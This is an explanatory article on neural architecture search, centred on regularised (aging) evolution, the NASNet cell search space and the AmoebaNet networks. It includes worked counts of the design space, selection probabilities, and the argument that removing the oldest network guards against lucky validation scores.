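# Regularised evolution and neural architecture search as loops of automated improvement

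## The search loop and the designs it can propose

Neural architecture search is the automated design of neural networks. A person defines a set of permitted designs and a way of scoring them. A program then proposes designs from that set, trains and scores each one, and uses the scores to choose what to propose next. Regularised evolution is one algorithm for making that choice. It keeps a pool of scored networks, copies a good one with a small random change, and removes the oldest network whenever it adds a new one. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues at Google Brain introduced it in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2018) and used it to find AmoebaNet-A, which they describe as the first evolved image classifier to surpass human designs. Neural architecture search is useful evidence on how far AI systems can improve other AI systems because it is an early case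 of computers doing some of the design work in AI research.

### Architecture, weights and data

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "frog", through a long series of simple numerical operations. Its architecture is the layout of those operations: which ones it has, how big they are, and which passes its result to which. Its weights are the numbers inside the operations. For example, a convolution, the standard operation in image networks, slides a small grid of multipliers (a filter) over the image and adds up the products at each position. If a network begins with a 3×3 convolution with 24 filters, that choice is part of its architecture. On a colour image, which has three channels, that convolution contains 3 × 3 × 3 × 24 = 648 multipliers, whose values are weights.

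Training sets the network's weights. It starts from random values, runs labelled examples through the network, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, over many passes through the data (epochs). This works because the error changes smoothly as a weight changes. An architecture in its raw form can't be adjusted in the same way, because a layer is either present or absent, and people mostly chose layouts by hand. *Neural Architecture Search*, a survey by Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018), calls this manual work time-consuming and error-prone, and gives that as the reason for the interest in automating it.

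Researchers split their labelled images into three sets. They train each network's weights on the training set. The search compares architectures by their scores on the validation set, which the networks never train on. Researchers use the test set only at the end, to measure the result they report in the paper. Keeping the validation and test sets separate matters more in a search than in ordinary work, because a program that keeps the best of thousands of validation scores will tend to select networks that happen to suit the validation images or that trained well by luck. The winner's validation score is therefore likely to be somewhat too high.

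Architecture searches often use two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplanes and frogs, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Searches usually set aside 5,000 of the training images for validation, leaving 45,000 for training. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, which Real and colleagues fed to their networks at 331 × 331 pixels. One pass through ImageNet at that size involves over 2,500 times as many pixels as one pass through CIFAR-10. Training thousands of candidates on ImageNet would therefore take too much computation, so the searches run on CIFAR-10 and only the best candidates are then trained on ImageNet.

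### The loop and its three parts

A search repeats four steps. The program first proposes a candidate architecture. It then trains the candidate's weights, from scratch in the simplest version. Next, it scores the trained network on the validation data, and that score is the candidate's fitness. Finally, it updates whatever it uses to propose candidates.

Methods differ mostly in how they propose architectures and how they update. Regularised evolution draws parents from the better members of random samples, and its update adds the new network to the pool and removes the oldest. With reinforcement learning, a second neural network (the controller) generates the architectures, and the update adjusts the controller's weights to make high-scoring designs more probable. Random search has no update, which makes it the natural baseline. More recent systems use a language model to propose architectures.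 In *CoLLM-NAS* (2025), the model receives the latest architectures and their scores, along with an instruction to revise its strategy for the next batch.

White, Safari and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Architecture Search*, a later and larger survey, write the goal of all these methods as

$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^*(a) = \operatorname{argmin}_w \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w, a)$$

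Here *a* is an architecture from the permitted set 𝒜, *w* stands for its weights, and the two ℒ terms are its errors (losses) on the validation and training data. The condition on the right is ordinary training, which looks for the weights that give *a* the lowest training error. The minimisation on the left is the search. Because training is nested inside the search, each new architecture requires a training run, which is why the subject is known for needing so much computation. In practice, neither problem is solved exactly. Training stops at weights that are good but not optimal, and they depend on the random starting point, so the same architecture can score slightly differently when trained again.

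Elsken and colleagues classify neural architecture search methods by three components. The search space is the set of architectures that a method can represent. The search strategy is the rule for moving through that space. The performance estimation strategy, or scoring method, assigns each architecture a score, using anything from a full training run to approximations that need less compute. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026), which is about reasoning in language models, still gives this division as the standard framework. However, White and colleagues point out that it cannot describe one-shot methods, which train one large network containing all the candidates, because these methods combine the search strategy and the scoring in a single process.

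Keeping the components separate mainly helps with assigning credit. If a team introduces a new search space, a new algorithm and a new training recipe together and gets a better network, nobody can tell from the result alone which of these was responsible. Real and colleagues make this complaint about their own field, where a search may look fast simply because its space is small, so they ran their comparison inside a space that someone else had designed.

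### From early neuroevolution to the large searches

Neural architecture search dates to the late 1980s at the latest, according to White and colleagues. The earliest evolutionary case that Elsken and colleagues know of is from 1989, when Miller and colleagues let a genetic algorithm propose architectures and trained the weights by backpropagation, the standard gradient method. Many later systems let evolution set the weights as well. The best known of these is NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which Stanley and Miikkulainen described in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* in 2002. NEAT starts from minimal networks and adds nodes and connections by mutation. It marks each new piece of structure with its historical origin, so that it can line up and cross two parents of different shapes without losing parts. It also groups similar networks into species, which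 gives a new structure some generations to tune its weights before it competes with the whole population. On pole-balancing tasks, NEAT ran 25 times faster than an earlier method that also evolved structure, and 5 times faster than one that evolved weights on a fixed layout. For supervised tasks with networks of millions of weights, however, gradient descent sets weights better than evolution does, so later evolutionary searches returned to the 1989 arrangement and evolved only the layout. Zoph and Le made the subject mainstream with a search by reinforcement learning, first posted in 2016, that occupied 800 GPUs for three to four weeks. In 2017, Real and others evolved image classifiers at large scale, and Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues published *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, which introduced the search space later used to test regularised evolution.

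That work is now standard teaching material. The lecture slides *Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search* (Miikkulainen, 2026) list AmoebaNet among the field's key successes and transformers, the architecture behind current language models, under future opportunities. The practical aims in the slides are networks that fit on small devices and networks for domains with little data, which are more modest goals than beating an ImageNet record.

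### The NASNet search space

Zoph and Le's original search proposed whole networks, layer by layer. Zoph and colleagues later observed that good human designs tended to repeat one module many times, so they fixed the overall network by hand and searched only for the module, which they called a cell. The resulting set of designs is the NASNet search space, which Real and colleagues used for all their main experiments.

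Every network in the space has three stacks of N normal cells, with a reduction cell between consecutive stacks and a classification layer at the end. A normal cell keeps the height and width of its input, while a reduction cell halves both. All the normal cells in a network share one layout and all the reduction cells share another, but each copy learns its own weights. The search therefore has to find only two small layouts, even though a network with N = 3 has nine normal cells and two reduction cells.

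Each cell receives two inputs, the output of the cell before it and the output of the cell before that. (The first cell receives two copies of the image.) These inputs are hidden states 0 and 1, where a hidden state is an intermediate result. The cell then builds new hidden states by pairwise combination. Each combination takes two existing hidden states, applies an operation to each, and adds the results. The sum becomes a new hidden state that any later combination can use. The two states in a combination may be the same, and so may the two operations.

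In the example that Real and colleagues draw, the first combination applies average pooling to state 0 and max pooling to state 1, then adds the results to make state 2. The second combination could use any of states 0, 1 and 2, but here it uses 0 and 1 again to make state 3. After the fifth and last combination, the cell has states 0 to 6. No combination here has used states 5 and 6, so the cell concatenates them (stacks them side by side without adding them) to form its output.

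The operations come from a fixed list. Real and colleagues used eight:

- the identity, which leaves its input unchanged;
- separable convolutions of size 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7, a cheaper kind that filters each channel on its own and then mixes the channels;
- a 3×3 dilated separable convolution, whose grid has gaps so that it covers a wider area;
- a 1×7 convolution followed by a 7×1 convolution;
- 3×3 average pooling and 3×3 max pooling, which take the mean or the largest value in each neighbourhood and have no weights.

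Zoph and colleagues list thirteen operations and also let the controller choose between adding and concatenating within a combination. In *Progressive Neural Architecture Search*, Liu, Zoph and colleagues (2017) cut the list to eight by dropping the operations that the earlier reinforcement-learning search had never used. They also dropped concatenation, which that search had never chosen. The results of one search therefore helped shape the space for the next, but people had to read those results and rewrite the list.

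In the eight-operation version, a combination takes four choices (two states and two operations), a cell takes twenty, and a complete candidate takes forty. A search in this space can vary only these forty choices. A mutation in regularised evolution changes one of them, while a controller generates them all in order.

### Enlarging a cell for ImageNet

A person sets two numbers that are not among the forty choices. N, the number of normal cells per stack, determines the network's depth. F, the number of filters in the first stack, determines its width, and the filter count doubles after each reduction cell. Because the forty choices do not depend on N, F or the image size, the same pair of cells can be used to build a small network or a very large one. The transfer from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet depends on this.

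Real and colleagues searched with N = 3 and F = 24, training each candidate for 25 epochs, until they had scored 20,000 candidates. They took the best 20 from each experiment, rebuilt them at N = 6 and F = 32, and trained the rebuilt networks for 600 epochs on CIFAR-10. The evolved architecture with the highest validation accuracy became AmoebaNet-A. They chose AmoebaNet-C by CIFAR-10 test accuracy instead, because they meant to benchmark it only on ImageNet. For ImageNet they made the network much wider, added a few layers called a stem at the front to shrink the larger images, and trained the weights from scratch. Zoph and colleagues had followed the same procedure with NASNet-A, after searching at N = 2 with 20 epochs per candidate.

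The published versions of AmoebaNet-A all use the same two cells:

| Data | N | F | Parameters (weights) | Result on held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 32 | 2.6 million | 3.40% error |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 36 | 3.2 million | 3.34% error |
| ImageNet | 6 | 190 | 86.7 million | 82.8% top-1 accuracy |
| ImageNet | 6 | 448 | 469 million | 83.9% top-1 accuracy |

Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the network's single best guess is right. The 83.9% was a record at the time, but the last 1.1 points came from the team raising F by hand from 190 to 448, not from the search. They stopped at 448 because they had run out of memory.

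In Real and colleagues' results, AmoebaNet-A with 86.7 million parameters leads the best hand-designed network, which reaches 81.5%, by 1.3 points. They left out SENet, another hand-designed network, because its creators had tested it on a different version of ImageNet. Zoph and colleagues include SENet at 82.7%, level with NASNet-A and 0.1 points below the 86.7-million-parameter AmoebaNet-A. SENet uses 145.8 million parameters, against 88.9 million for NASNet-A. At that scale, the searched cells roughly matched the accuracy of the best human design in a considerably smaller network, which is a real gain but a narrower one than the 1.3 points suggest.

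### How many designs the space contains

The first combination in a cell chooses each of its two inputs from 2 hidden states, the next from 3, and so on up to 6 for the fifth. Each of the ten inputs also gets one of 8 operations. One cell therefore has

(2 · 3 · 4 · 5 · 6)² × 8¹⁰ = 518,400 × 1,073,741,824 ≈ 5.6 × 10¹⁴

possible descriptions, the figure that Liu and colleagues also reach. A candidate consists of a normal cell and a reduction cell that vary independently, so the number of candidates is the square of this, about 3.1 × 10²⁹.

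Many of these descriptions are duplicates. In a cell with a single combination, for example, each half of the combination has 2 × 8 = 16 possibilities, which makes 16 × 16 = 256 descriptions. Addition gives the same sum in either order, so these describe only 16 × 17 / 2 = 136 distinct cells. For the full five combinations, Liu and colleagues put the number of distinct cells at about 10¹², which implies about 10²⁴ distinct pairs of cells.

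Published sizes for the original thirteen-operation space differ by seven orders of magnitude. Liu and colleagues give 10²⁸, and White and colleagues 10³⁵. Applying the arithmetic above to thirteen operations and two ways of combining gives about 5 × 10³⁶ descriptions, counting duplicates, so the larger figure looks closer, but neither paper shows a derivation next to its number. Modest changes to the rules can change these totals by many orders of magnitude. The space in *DARTS* (2018), a method that searches by gradient descent, builds four new states per cell from seven operations and has about 10¹⁸ pairs. Real and colleagues also tried a version with nineteen operations and fifteen combinations, for which the same counting rule gives about 10⁶⁵ descriptions of just one cell.

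A search in the NASNet space tries about 20,000 candidates, which is one in every 5 × 10¹⁹ designs even using the reduced figure of 10²⁴. Such a sparse search can succeed only if good designs are common or if one design's score helps predict the scores of similar designs. Good designs do seem to be common here, since Zoph and colleagues found that even randomly drawn designs performed reasonably well.

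### What people fix before the search starts

A space of 10²⁴ designs sounds nearly unrestricted, but all of them are close relatives. Before the first candidate trains, the designers have already settled:

- the outer layout, including the three stacks, the positions of the reduction cells, the rule that each cell reads the two before it, and the rule that all normal cells are alike;
- the form of a cell, with exactly five combinations, addition as the only way to combine (in the eight-operation version), and concatenation of whatever is left over;
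- the list of operations, which Zoph and colleagues compiled "based on their prevalence in the CNN literature", CNN being short for convolutional neural network;
- the inside of each operation, such as the activation function, the order of activation, convolution and normalisation, and the practice of applying every separable convolution twice, which had worked better in preliminary trials;
- N, F and the doubling of filters after each reduction;
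- the training recipe, from the learning-rate schedule and the number of epochs to a technique called ScheduledDropPath that randomly switches off paths within a cell during the long final training;
- the dataset, the use of accuracy as the goal, and the search algorithm with its settings.

No series of mutations in the NASNet space can produce a new activation function, a network whose early cells differ from its late ones, or an attention layer of the kind that transformers use. Mutations also cannot change how a candidate learns, although the large-scale evolutionary search of 2017 had allowed them to change the learning rate.

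The designers accepted these limits to make the search more efficient. Zoph and colleagues estimate that searching for cells was about seven times as efficient as the earlier search for whole networks, after allowing for faster hardware, and the cells they found were better. White and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which hand-picked decisions make a good architecture easier to find but a truly novel one less likely. The designers of the NASNet space took most of their decisions from networks that already worked, so a search there mostly recombines parts that human researchers had invented and tested.

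Researchers sometimes also worked on a design after the search. To make AmoebaNet-D, Real and colleagues examined the record of an evolution experiment, identified three kinds of operation swap that were still raising fitness late in the run, and made more swaps of those kinds by hand. They then tuned the network for training speed, and it won a Stanford competition for training an ImageNet classifier to a set accuracy at the lowest cost, which was $49.30.

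## How regularised evolution produces and selects networks

### The 2017 search

The search that led to regularised evolution constrained networks far less than the NASNet space does. In *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers*, Real, Moore and colleagues (2017) tested whether evolution could match hand-designed networks from a trivial starting point, with no human involvement once a run had begun. Each run started with 1,000 copies of a single-layer network that had no convolutions and classified images very badly. Mutations could add as much depth as the hardware allowed.

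The team picked eleven mutations that resembled changes a human designer might try:

- inserting a convolution or removing one;
- inserting an identity connection;
- adding or removing a skip connection, which carries a result past one or more layers;
- changing a convolution's filter size, its number of channels, or its stride (the distance the filter moves at each step);
- changing the learning rate;
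- resetting the weights to random values;
- changing nothing, so that the copy simply trains for longer.

When a mutation changed a number, the new value was random, within a range around the old one. For example, a convolution with 10 channels could mutate into one with anywhere from 5 to 20.

The search ran on 250 computers, or workers, which all repeated the same steps. A worker picked two networks at random and compared their validation accuracy. It deleted the worse one, then copied the better one, mutated the copy, trained it and added it to the population. Each training run lasted 25,600 steps of 50 images, or about 28 passes through the training set, which is too short for a large network to finish learning. The mutated copy, or child, therefore inherited its parent's weights in every layer whose shape the mutation had not changed. Training accumulated from parent to child, so the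 winning network was ready to use when the search ended.

Five runs on CIFAR-10 reached an average test accuracy of 94.1%, and the best network reached 94.6%. A single run with the same settings on CIFAR-100, a harder collection with 100 classes, reached 77.0%. ResNet, a hand-designed network, had scored 93.4% on CIFAR-10 and 72.8% on CIFAR-100, but the best human designs of the time were more accurate than the evolved networks. DenseNet, for example, scored 96.7% and 82.8%. One version of Wide ResNet, another hand-designed network, scored 96.0% on CIFAR-10 and was within the search space. The search therefore missed at least one good design that people had already found, although differences in training may explain some of the gap.

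In one control, the team switched off selection, so that workers copied and deleted networks at random, and the search reached only 87.3% accuracy in the same time on the same hardware. This comparison somewhat overstates the value of selection, because the random version produced mostly small networks and used about 1/450 as much computation to train them. In a second control, the team switched off weight inheritance instead, and the search reached 92.2%.

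Because networks inherited weights, one whose ancestors had gone through several "change nothing" mutations had trained for longer than its rivals, so a poor architecture could outscore a better one. To test this, the team took populations that had stopped improving and reset all their weights. Accuracy fell, then rose above its previous level. Across ten experiments, three resets in a row tended to bring an improvement. The fitness scores had evidently reflected the length of training as well as the quality of the architecture.

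Real (2018), in *Using Evolutionary AutoML to Discover Neural Network Architectures*, describes the next project as an attempt to combine evolution with hand design. His team adopted the NASNet space, in which an expert had already ruled out large-scale mistakes. They also trained every child network from scratch and removed the oldest network instead of the worse of a pair.

### The algorithm step by step

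Regularised evolution has three settings: the population size P, the sample size S, and the total number of networks to score, C. Real and colleagues used P = 100, S = 25 and C = 20,000. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Create an empty population and an empty history. The population is a queue, which keeps its members in order of arrival. The history will hold every network that the search scores.
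2. Generate a random architecture, with every design in the search space equally likely. Train it, measure its validation accuracy, and add it to the back of the queue and to the history. Repeat until the population has P members.
3. Draw S networks from the population at random, with replacement. Every draw is from all P members, so the same network can come up more than once.
4. Take the network with the highest validation accuracy in the sample as the parent. The parent stays in the population.
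5. Copy the parent's architecture and apply one mutation to the copy.
6. Train the resulting child from random weights and measure its validation accuracy.
7. Add the child to the back of the queue and to the history.
8. Remove the network at the front of the queue, which is the oldest.
9. Repeat steps 3 to 8 until the history holds C networks, then return the one with the highest accuracy in the whole history.

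A child joins the population even if it scores badly, and the oldest network leaves even if it is the best, so until the final step accuracy affects the search only through the choice of parent in step 4. The history is necessary because a network stays in the population for only 100 of the 19,900 cycles, and the best one may have left long before the end.

### The three mutations

Regularised evolution changes at most one of a candidate's forty choices at a time, either an input or an operation in one half of a pairwise combination.

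The hidden-state mutation changes an input. It randomly picks the normal or reduction cell, then one of its five combinations, then one of that combination's two halves. It replaces the hidden state there with another from the same cell, provided this doesn't create a loop. The operation mutation picks a half in the same way, but replaces its operation with a random one from the list of eight.

The identity mutation copies the architecture unchanged. It has a probability of 0.05, which Real and colleagues chose arbitrarily and did not tune, and the other two mutations split the remaining 95% equally. In the 2017 search, the equivalent mutation meant further training. Here the child starts again from random weights, so the identity mutation retests the same architecture. About 1,000 of the 19,900 children are such repeats.

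If a hidden state can be replaced only by one that comes earlier in the cell, each parent has 200 possible children, of which 60 differ from it in one input and 140 in one operation. The whole space contains about 3.1 × 10²⁹ descriptions, but at most forty mutations are needed to turn any candidate into any other.

All of these mutations start from a single parent. In 2017 the team also tried three ways of combining two parents, such as joining their architectures side by side, but none improved the results.

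### One cycle on a small cell

Suppose a population has five networks, A to E, ordered from oldest to newest. Their validation accuracies (invented for this example) are 88%, 86%, 91%, 87% and 89%. With S = 3, the algorithm randomly draws B, E and B again. E has the highest accuracy in the sample, so it becomes the parent, even though C, which wasn't drawn, is more accurate.

To keep the example short, let E's normal cell have two combinations instead of five:

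- state 2 = average pooling of state 0 + 3×3 separable convolution of state 1;
- state 3 = identity of state 0 + 3×3 separable convolution of state 2.

States 0 and 1 are the inputs to the cell. State 3 is the only state that no combination uses, so it is the output.

Now suppose that a hidden-state mutation lands on the second half of the second combination and replaces state 2 with state 1. The second line becomes:

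- state 3 = identity of state 0 + 3×3 separable convolution of state 1.

Because the mutation changed one input, no combination uses state 2 any longer, and the cell now concatenates states 2 and 3 to form its output. An operation mutation in the same place might have replaced the separable convolution with max pooling and left all the connections unchanged.

The child, F, trains from scratch and scores 90%. It joins the back of the queue, and A leaves from the front, although B and D both have lower scores than A. The next cycle draws from B, C, D, E and F.

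Real and colleagues found that in the final populations, the number of states feeding a cell's output was on average three standard deviations above what random architectures would have. When they trained networks that differed in this number, those with more of these states were more accurate.

### Running the loop on many machines

Many evolutionary methods, including NEAT, work in generations, so every network in the population has to finish training before the algorithm produces the next set. This wastes machine time when training times differ. If four machines each train one network, and the networks need 2, 3, 3 and 8 hours, the generation takes 8 hours and the machines spend only 16 of their combined 32 hours training.

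The workers in regularised evolution don't have to wait for one another or communicate directly. When a worker finishes a network, it adds the network to the population, draws a new sample from it, and starts on the next child. In the 2017 search, the workers shared only a file system, in which each network had its own folder. If two workers tried to change the same network at once, one of them abandoned the attempt and tried again.

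Running in parallel changes the search. Real and colleagues used 450 GPUs and trained each network on one of them. While a typical child is training, about 450 other networks finish, replacing the population of 100 more than four times, so the child's parent is usually gone by the time the child has a score. Parallel training also shortens the lines of descent. Although the search runs for 19,900 cycles, each GPU trains only about 44 of the 20,000 networks, one after another, so a typical line of descent can include only about 44 mutations.

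Networks that train quickly can fit more generations into the same time. Real and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that this may have favoured fast networks even though the fitness score does not include speed. This would help explain why the evolved networks needed relatively little computation.

### How strongly the algorithm favours good networks

The sample size S determines how strongly the search concentrates on its best networks. In a population of 100, a single draw misses the best network with probability 0.99. All S draws miss it with probability 0.99^S, so the best network becomes the parent with probability

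$$1 - 0.99^S$$

This gives 2% for S = 2, 22% for S = 25 and 39% for S = 50. More generally, the network ranked r-th out of P becomes the parent when no draw lands on a better network and at least one lands on it, which has probability

$$\left(\frac{P-r+1}{P}\right)^S - \left(\frac{P-r}{P}\right)^S$$

Real and colleagues tried five combinations of P and S, and P = 100 with S = 25 worked best. The table applies the formulas to all five, with S = 1 added for comparison. The fourth column gives the expected number of children for a network that remains the best throughout its P cycles in the population.

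| P | S | Chance per cycle that the best network is the parent | Expected children of a network that stays best | Chance per cycle that the parent is from the worse half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1% | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 2 | 2% | 2 | 25% |
| 100 | 25 | 22% | 22 | 1 in 34 million |
| 100 | 50 | 39% | 39 | 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| 64 | 16 | 22% | 14 | 1 in 65,536 |
| 20 | 20 | 64% | 13 | 1 in 1 million |

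The average network has one child, because 100 cycles produce 100 children for a population of 100. At the chosen setting, a network that stays best for its whole life has about 22. Few networks do, since one of the 100 networks added in that time may well be better. The three best networks at any moment provide 53% of the parents, and the ten best provide 93%. A network in the worse half will almost certainly never have a child, although it stays in the population as long as the best one does.

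The rows for 100/25 and 64/16 have the same chance per cycle because that chance depends almost entirely on the ratio of S to P. But a network stays in the smaller population for 64 cycles instead of 100, so the best network there produces fewer children.

With S = 1, the sample is a single network, which becomes the parent whatever its score, so all 100 networks are equally likely to be the parent. Because the removal step ignores scores too, accuracy has no effect on the search until the end, when the algorithm picks the best network from the history. Real and colleagues call this a type of random search, although the designs aren't drawn independently, because each child resembles its parent.

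A large S has the opposite risk, since most children will then be variants of a few networks that may have scored well by chance. Each network's short life limits that risk, because even the best one stops producing children after P cycles.

### AmoebaNet-A and its relatives

The main product of these runs was AmoebaNet-A, which had a test error of 3.34% on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.41% for NASNet-A at nearly the same size. This difference is close to the uncertainty of ±0.06 points that Real and colleagues report. They also warn that they could not ensure that the two networks had the same training code or came from the same number of experiments. AmoebaNet-A's advantage in size is clearer, because its smallest version matches NASNet-A's error with about a fifth fewer weights.

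On ImageNet, the version of AmoebaNet-A with 87 million weights reaches 82.8% accuracy, between NASNet-A (82.7%) and PNASNet-5 (82.9%), which came from the progressive search by Liu and colleagues. The best earlier evolved network in the team's comparison had reached 79.7%, so evolution had caught up with the other search methods but not clearly passed them. The larger version of AmoebaNet-A set the record of 83.9%, but it needs 4.5 times as much computation per image. Another team later enlarged AmoebaNet-A further and reached 84.3%.

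Real and colleagues also describe three other AmoebaNets, which came from less controlled procedures:

- AmoebaNet-B came from a search with nineteen operations instead of eight, which ran on Google's own TPU chips and trained each candidate for 50 epochs. It set a CIFAR-10 record of 2.13% error with the help of cutout, a technique that hides part of each training image.
- AmoebaNet-C was a promising network that the team picked while the main experiments were still running, because it was unusually accurate for its size. It later held the ImageNet record after another group trained it with more advanced data augmentation (altering the training images to add variety).
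- AmoebaNet-D was AmoebaNet-B with the team's hand-made operation swaps.

In AmoebaNet-D's normal cell, the team replaced a 3×3 separable convolution with a 1×7 convolution followed by a 7×1 convolution. In the reduction cell, they replaced a 5×5 separable convolution with the same pair and a 3×3 separable convolution with average pooling. All three changes are operation mutations that the algorithm could have made itself, but people chose them after studying which changes had worked, whereas the algorithm draws each mutation at random and does not learn which kinds tend to help.

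The team also cut the numerical precision from 32 bits to 16, adjusted the learning-rate schedule and used a short, wide network with N = 2 and F = 256. In the Stanford competition on training cost, AmoebaNet-D beat the runner-up, a ResNet on the same hardware, by 16%. Evolution explains only part of that result, and the team ran no tests to separate its effect from that of the manual changes.

### ImageNet accuracy now

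AmoebaNet-A's record is now well out of date. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ViT-5*, improved a transformer for images by testing changes to its components, and trained it on the standard ImageNet images alone. With 87 million weights, it reaches 84.2% accuracy on images of 224 × 224 pixels and 85.4% at 384 × 384. A network the size of the smaller AmoebaNet-A now beats the version with 469 million weights. Wang and colleagues also list 85.1% on the larger images for ConvNeXt, a hand-designed convolutional network of similar size, so transformers are not the only reason for the improvement. Training methods have changed too, so the gap doesn't measure progress in architecture alone.

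Networks that learn from other data before they train on ImageNet score higher. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) reports 91.1% for a network that first learned from images paired with text. Its training used Lion, an optimisation algorithm found by an automated search. The record seems to have changed little since. Codesota's *ImageNet-1K* leaderboard, with data from April 2026, lists 91.0% in first place and omits the 91.1% result.

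Further gains on this measure would be hard to interpret. Peychev, Müller and colleagues point out in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* that many ImageNet labels are wrong or ambiguous, and that the best networks already get over 95% when scored against improved labels.

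## Why the oldest network is removed instead of the worst

Removing the oldest network at every step can discard the best one, but Real and colleagues suggest that the rule helps because a network's score is partly luck. The same architecture scores slightly differently each time it trains, so a search that trains each network once cannot distinguish a good architecture from an ordinary one that happened to train well.

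### How much luck the best score contains

Suppose that 100 equally good architectures each average 90% accuracy over many training runs, but single runs vary with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, roughly the noise Real and colleagues observed in their own networks. If the noise is normally distributed, the highest of 100 scores is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top network will score about 92.5% although it is no better than the other 99. Among 20,000 equally good architectures, the top score would be about 4 points too high.

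Architectures in a real search do differ, so part of a high score is deserved. If their true quality varies with standard deviation τ and the noise has standard deviation σ, a network that scores x points above the average has an expected true advantage of

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,x$$

Assume that the networks' true accuracies and the noise in measuring them are both normally distributed, with standard deviations τ and σ. When τ and σ are both 1 point, half of any measured lead is real on average. The share is likely to fall as a search goes on, because the population comes to consist of close relatives, which differ less in true accuracy. If τ drops to 0.3 points while σ stays at 1, only 8% of a lead is real on average.

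### What happens when the search removes the worst

Non-aging evolution removes the worst network in each sample, so a network with a lucky score is almost never removed. With P = 100 and S = 25, the top scorer is removed only if all 25 draws land on it, which has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. If it stayed on top for 1,000 cycles, it would have about 220 children, ten times as many as it would have under regularised evolution.

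Better networks also rarely displace it. In the example above, a child has to score more than 92.5% to take over the top place. A child no better than its parent does so about once in 160 attempts, and one that is truly a full point better does so only once in 15.

Over a long run, networks with lucky scores can fill the whole population. Suppose all architectures in a space are equally good, and a search always removes the worst-scoring network in its population. After 20,000 networks, the population would consist of the 100 luckiest, with an average score 2.9 points too high. Its measured accuracy would rise throughout the run even though nothing had improved. If the search removed the oldest network instead, the population would always be the 100 most recent, and their average score would stay close to the true value.

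Removing the oldest network doesn't protect the final choice from lucky scores, however, because the search still returns the network with the highest score in its history. That is a good reason to retrain the leading candidates afterwards, as Real and colleagues did.

### Why a design has to retrain well

Regularised evolution removes each network after 100 cycles, so a design can last longer only through the network's children, which train from scratch. If the networks trained one at a time, a parent's last child could arrive at most 100 networks after it. The initial population is the first 100 networks and another 19,900 follow, so a lineage that lasts the whole run would have to pass through at least 199 generations.

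The minimum was lower in the large experiments, where about 450 other networks finished while a typical child was training. The gap between parent and child could therefore reach about 550 places, so a surviving lineage needed at least about 36 generations. A design is still unlikely to survive anywhere near that many by luck alone. With normally distributed noise, an average network has a 16% chance of scoring at least a point too high, and the chance of this happening five times in a row is about 1 in 10,000.

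This is why Real and colleagues call the method regularised evolution. In machine learning, regularisation usually means adding a constraint, such as a penalty on large weights, that stops a network from fitting accidental features of its training data. Real and colleagues use the word in its broader mathematical sense of adding information to prevent overfitting. Aging adds the requirement that an architecture retrain well, which should stop the search from fitting noise in the scores.

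A child is rarely an exact retest of its parent. Identity mutations occur 5% of the time, so a lineage of 199 generations contains about ten exact copies. In nearly all other cases, the child shares 39 of its 40 choices with its parent. The search therefore mostly retests inherited structure, such as a pair of operations that recurs down the lineage. A child's score combines the effects of what it inherited, its own mutation, and new noise. If single mutations often change accuracy by more than the noise does, a child's poor score is weak evidence about its parent.

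Real and colleagues also propose a simpler benefit, that aging makes the search explore more designs. The whole population is replaced every 100 cycles, so the search cannot concentrate for long on a few networks that scored well early. This could help even if every score were exact, so evidence that aging works does not by itself show that it works by filtering out noise.

### Experiments with the two rules

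Real and colleagues compared the rules mainly in small experiments on ordinary processors, with narrow networks (F = 8) that trained for only four epochs. They used five combinations of search space and dataset:

- greyscale CIFAR-10 with the usual NASNet space, with a version that has nineteen operations, and with a version that has nineteen operations and fifteen combinations per cell;
- MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with the usual space;
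- greyscale ImageNet with the usual space.

In each case they ran both algorithms several times and took the average test accuracy of the 100 networks with the best validation scores. Aging evolution did significantly better in four of the five cases, and in the two larger search spaces every aging run beat every non-aging run. It did not do significantly better on ImageNet, where the runs had to be extremely short because training was slow. This fits the noise explanation, since lucky networks would have had little time to dominate, but also any other explanation in which the benefit of aging builds up gradually.

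In further runs on greyscale CIFAR-10, the team varied the population size P and the sample size S, and removing the oldest network worked better than removing the worst at most settings. This matters because few teams could tune P and S at full scale.

There is much less evidence at full scale: one aging run, one comparable non-aging run, and one non-aging run with the settings of the 2017 search. The aging run did best, but with only one run of each kind, nobody can tell how much of the difference was chance. Real and colleagues claim only that these runs provide "some verification" of the small experiments.

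To test the noise explanation more directly, they built a toy problem without neural networks. A candidate is a string of D bits, and its score is the fraction of zeros plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, or 1 percentage point. The best string is all zeros, and noise is the only difficulty. Each search could score 10,000 strings. They tuned the two algorithms separately for every value of D, averaging 100 simulations for each combination of settings.

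The algorithms performed about equally well on short strings. Aging pulled ahead as D increased and was never worse. The role of D makes sense because changing one bit changes the true score by 1/D. The table gives the probability that a string with one more zero than another also gets the higher score:

| Bits (D) | True gain from one bit | Chance that the better string scores higher |
|---|---|---|
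| 10 | 10 points | nearly 100% |
| 100 | 1 point | 76% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 points | 53% |

Longer strings thus make each improvement harder to detect, and aging helped most where improvements were hardest to detect. However, longer strings also need more improvements to reach the optimum. Real and colleagues report no simulations without noise, so the toy problem cannot show how much of aging's advantage came from noise. They call the result circumstantial evidence and their explanation a conjecture.

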